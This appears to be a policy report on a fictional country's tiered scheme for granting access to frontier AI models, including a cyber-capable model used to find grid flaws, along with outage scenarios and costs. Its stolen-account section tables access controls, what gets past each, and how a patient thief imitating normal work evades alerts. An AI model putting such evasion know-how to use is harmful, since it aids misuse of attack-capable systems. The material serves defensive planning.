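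The office can correct its own mistakes the same day. It has no power to reverse a refusal by Anthropic.

Aldria takes two terms for tier 4 from Hurel and colleagues. They recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, and suggest that evaluators report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours in return for legal protection for good-faith research. Aldria sets the limit at 24 hours.

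### A grid operator's first year

Aldria's grid operator has twelve security staff, five of whom test its systems by attacking them. It wants to use Mythos 5.2 to search for flaws in the software that runs its substations. On day 1 it sends the Access Office its safety case, the testers' names and the repair dates of its last ten serious flaws. The office compares those dates with reports the operator has already filed with its regulator. The typical repair took 40 days, within the office's limit of 60. On day 15 the office approves the operator and four of the testers. It rejects the fifth, who also works for a company that sells hacking tools.

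The operator then applies to Anthropic. Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an applicant for its top tier, Specialized Access, and that the lowest tier, Defense Access, suits most operators. Aldria's operator asks for the middle tier, Red Team Access, because its testers need to prove that a flaw can be exploited. It submits its entry in the sector register, proof of its legal security duties and a redacted old test report, and confirms that it controls its testers' devices and limits outgoing network traffic. It receives Defense Access on day 17 and, after a longer review, Red Team Access on day 45.

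The testers first use the model on day 50, in a laboratory with a copy of the substation software and no link to the live grid. Anthropic forbids physical damage in every tier, and a careless test on real equipment could black out a town. Before they begin, the testers confirm that the laboratory can connect to Anthropic's service and nothing else.

On day 60 the model reports that a protective relay, which disconnects a power line when it detects a fault, accepts commands without a password. A tester reproduces the attack by hand the next morning. The scheme allows 24 hours from that confirmation to tell the manufacturer and the national cyber agency. The operator also blocks remote access to the relays that afternoon, so its engineers temporarily have to drive to substations. The agency finds three other utilities with the same relay and tells them to block remote access too, without explaining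 the flaw.

The manufacturer takes 50 days to write a fix and the operator takes 40 more to install it everywhere, so the work finishes on day 151. If Mythos 5.2 came out on day 1, an open model of similar skill might appear at about the same time, going by the five-month gap AISI measured for Mythos 5. The block on remote access therefore did more to protect the grid in those months than the fix did. For part of that time, Anthropic's logs also contained a description of the flaw.

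In month seven an auditor picks 40 sessions at random and asks for the written permission for each test. One test has none, because the tester had used the model to test a supplier's website after only a friendly phone call. This breaks Aldria's rules and probably Anthropic's, since Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems. The office suspends that tester for a month and takes no action against the rest of the team.

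Approval lapses after a year unless the operator reapplies. By then the operator has found 30 serious flaws, repaired 24 and set dates for repairing the other six, so the office renews its approval. If the operator had repaired only five, the office would have moved it down to tier 2 and sent engineers to help with repairs, since finding more flaws would have done it little good.

### Eighteen days without foreign models

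The June controls lasted 18 days, 12 of them working days. Suppose an order of the same length stopped every hosted American model in Aldria. Tier 1 users normally send ten requests each per working day, or 12 million in total over the period, and tier 2 users send twenty each, or 2.4 million.

The local fallback is two installations of 64 chips, each running Kimi K3. Aldria reserves a quarter of the capacity for tier 3 and gives tier 2 priority for the rest. The calculation uses the slow and fast speeds from the earlier sizing of Kimi K3 and an assumed middle speed. It spreads requests evenly over an eight-hour day.

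| Arrangement | Tier 1 requests that stop | Tier 2 requests that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One American supplier | 12 million | 2.4 million |
| Two American suppliers | 12 million | 2.4 million |
| Local fallback, slow (2,100 requests an hour per site) | 12 million | 2.1 million |
| Local fallback, middle (10,000) | 12 million | 1.0 million |
| Local fallback, fast (45,000) | 7.9 million | None |

The second American supplier does not help because the order covers both. The fallback's value depends mostly on how well its engineers tune it before the emergency.

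If each request saves five minutes, tier 1 loses a million working hours. Covering tier 1 fully at the middle speed would take another twelve or thirteen installations, costing $24–40 million. Aldria decides to let most of this work stop, since officials can write their own letters for three weeks. At the middle speed, the fallback saves tier 2 about 120,000 hours, worth $4.8 million at an assumed $40 an hour. This is roughly what the fallback costs in a year.

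Without a fallback, all 150 defenders in tier 3 lose their model. If they can fall back on Kimi K3, their share of the machines can run 64 agents at once at the slow settings, which is enough to give each defender an eight-hour run every day if some runs happen overnight. Kimi K3 is weaker at attacks than Mythos 5.2, so the defenders would miss some flaws. Evaluators have no substitute, because testing Kimi K3 does little to help them assess a model they can no longer reach.

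An exact repeat of the June order would do much less damage, because it left Anthropic's other models available. Tier 1 users would notice nothing, and tier 2 users could switch to an older Claude model that evening. Only tier 3 users would urgently need a second supplier, and that supplier might face restrictions too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in late June. An Aldrian agency that moved to OpenAI then could have used the models already on sale, but not GPT-5.6.

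### A stolen account

Suppose one of the grid operator's testers falls for a phishing email on a Friday evening, and a thief gets the password and a session token, a temporary pass that saves the user from logging in again. Nobody notices for 60 hours. Tokens are a realistic target. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens of a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce accounts and took large volumes of customer data, according to Hurel and colleagues.

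| Control | What it limits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Makes the password useless by itself | A stolen token |
| Tokens that expire after an hour | Cuts 60 hours of use to one | A thief who controls the laptop and can collect new tokens |
| Connections only from the operator's devices | Stops the thief from using the token elsewhere | The same |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Keeps tools on the operator's network from attacking outside targets | Instructions the thief copies out and uses elsewhere |
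| Spending cap of $550 a day per tester | Allows about six long attack attempts a day, at the $85 AISI paid for each | One attempt that succeeds |
| Moving findings to a separate system every evening | Exposes one day's flaws instead of a year's | That day's flaws |
| Automatic alerts for odd hours or unfamiliar targets | Shortens the 60 hours | A patient thief who imitates normal work |

The controls work best together. A thief with only the token can use the model for at most an hour, and not from another machine. A thief who has taken over the laptop can keep using the model within the spending cap until someone investigates an alert. The list of unrepaired flaws in the national grid may be worth more to that thief than the model, so clearing the workspace each evening is one of the most useful and cheapest controls.

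The operator could also lose its access because of the theft. If Anthropic sees the account being used to attack third parties, it may suspend the whole organisation just when its defenders need the model most. A second American supplier is useful here, although it offered no protection against the government order.

The same theft matters less in tier 1, where the thief gains access to a model that anyone can buy and to whatever files the official could open. In tier 4 it could expose an unreleased model and notes on how to break its safeguards, so evaluators' accounts close on the day a project ends.

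### What the scheme costs

Prices for hosted use vary as much as a hundredfold between models. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Access with reduced safeguards need not cost extra. Mythos 5.2 has the same rates as Fable 5.2, according to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, and OpenAI charges its vetted Daybreak Blue users the ordinary rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

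The estimate assumes 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per request, 220 working days a year, and staff who cost $100,000 each. OpenAI charges 10% more for processing in a chosen region, and the estimate assumes the same surcharge for Anthropic's models. With the surcharge, a request costs about 4 cents with GPT-6 Sol and 16 cents with Fable 5.2. An "agent-day" is one agent reading 5 million tokens and writing 250,000, which costs $55 with Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

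| | Low use | High use | Yearly cost, with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 5 requests a day each | 20 requests a day each | $5–18 million |
| Tier 2 | 10 requests a day each | 30 requests a day each, and one user in ten runs an agent | $6–26 million |
| Tier 3 | 1 agent-day per defender per day | 10 agent-days | $4–20 million |
| Tier 4 | 1 agent-day per evaluator per day | 10 agent-days | $3–5 million |
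| Local fallback | Aldria buys the chips | Aldria rents them | $3–6 million |
| Total | | | $21–75 million |

The fallback row covers the purchase of 128 chips, spread over four years, plus $2–3 million a year for engineers and power. Its rental price is the $2.60 an hour that GMI Cloud, an AI chip rental company, charges for an Nvidia H200. Aldria would have to find a similar price at home, because the next American order could apply to machines rented in the United States.

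The number of agents in tier 1 affects the total most, and the table is based on having none. The figures below show how much each change, made alone, adds to the low total of $21 million.

| Change | Added yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One tier 1 official in ten runs an agent every day, on GPT-6 Sol | $30 million |
| Tier 3 uses ten agent-days per defender instead of one | $16 million |
| Tier 1 sends 20 requests a day instead of 5 | $13 million |
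| Tier 1 uses Fable 5.2 instead of GPT-6 Sol | $13 million |
| The scheme needs twice as many staff, apart from the fallback's engineers | $9 million |

If every tier 1 official ran an agent, the added cost would be about $300 million. Falling token prices may not prevent this increase. CloudZero reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 but about twice as much per task at maximum effort, which implies that it uses roughly 2.5 times as many tokens per task.

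Aldria can reduce the bill without banning agents. Agents often reread the same text, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated input it has stored, instead of $8. If 90% of an agent's input were stored text, an agent-day would cost about $16. OpenAI discounts some models by 30% to 40% for background work that can wait two to eight hours, which would suit a tax office sorting the day's letters overnight. Aldria should also give each ministry a monthly budget, because a careless setting on one agent can cost more than an entire office's ordinary questions.

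### How the four positions would change it

People who trust developers to choose their users would remove the Access Office from tier 3 and let firms apply directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. The grid operator would have started two weeks sooner, and Aldria would save about $2 million a year on staff. But the government would not know which firms had the model or whether they fixed the flaws they found. It would also depend on the developer to notice the fifth tester's second job.

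US officials who want the producing state to decide would ask to approve the tier 3 list. They might know that an applicant works for a hostile intelligence service when neither Aldria nor Anthropic does. But Aldria would have to tell Washington who defends its grid and which systems they test, and accept refusals without explanation. It would also lose its published rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes the White House's "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after and poorly understood. If American companies can't tell how it works, Aldrian companies will find it even harder.

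Negotiators would keep all four tiers and attach them to a treaty. The treaty would list the 150 people in tier 3 and require any new American control to exempt them, so they would keep working through the 18 days. Washington would want something in exchange. Aldria might have to match American export controls, much as Western states coordinated their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a Cold War committee called COCOM. It might also have to keep Chinese models off government networks, and would then have to replace Kimi with an American open model such as Amazon's Ergo, which is weaker than the newest Kimi.

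Supporters of sovereign inference would move tiers 1 and 2 onto Aldria's own machines. At the middle speed, this would take 15 installations if requests arrived evenly, or 55 if everyone sent five in the busiest hour, so the hardware would cost roughly $30–175 million. An American order would then not stop either tier. But officials would give up the strongest models, and the state would need engineers whom private firms also want to hire. If tier 3 moved too, Aldria's defenders would lose their head start, because the grid operator could find the flaw in its relays only once attackers could download the same model.
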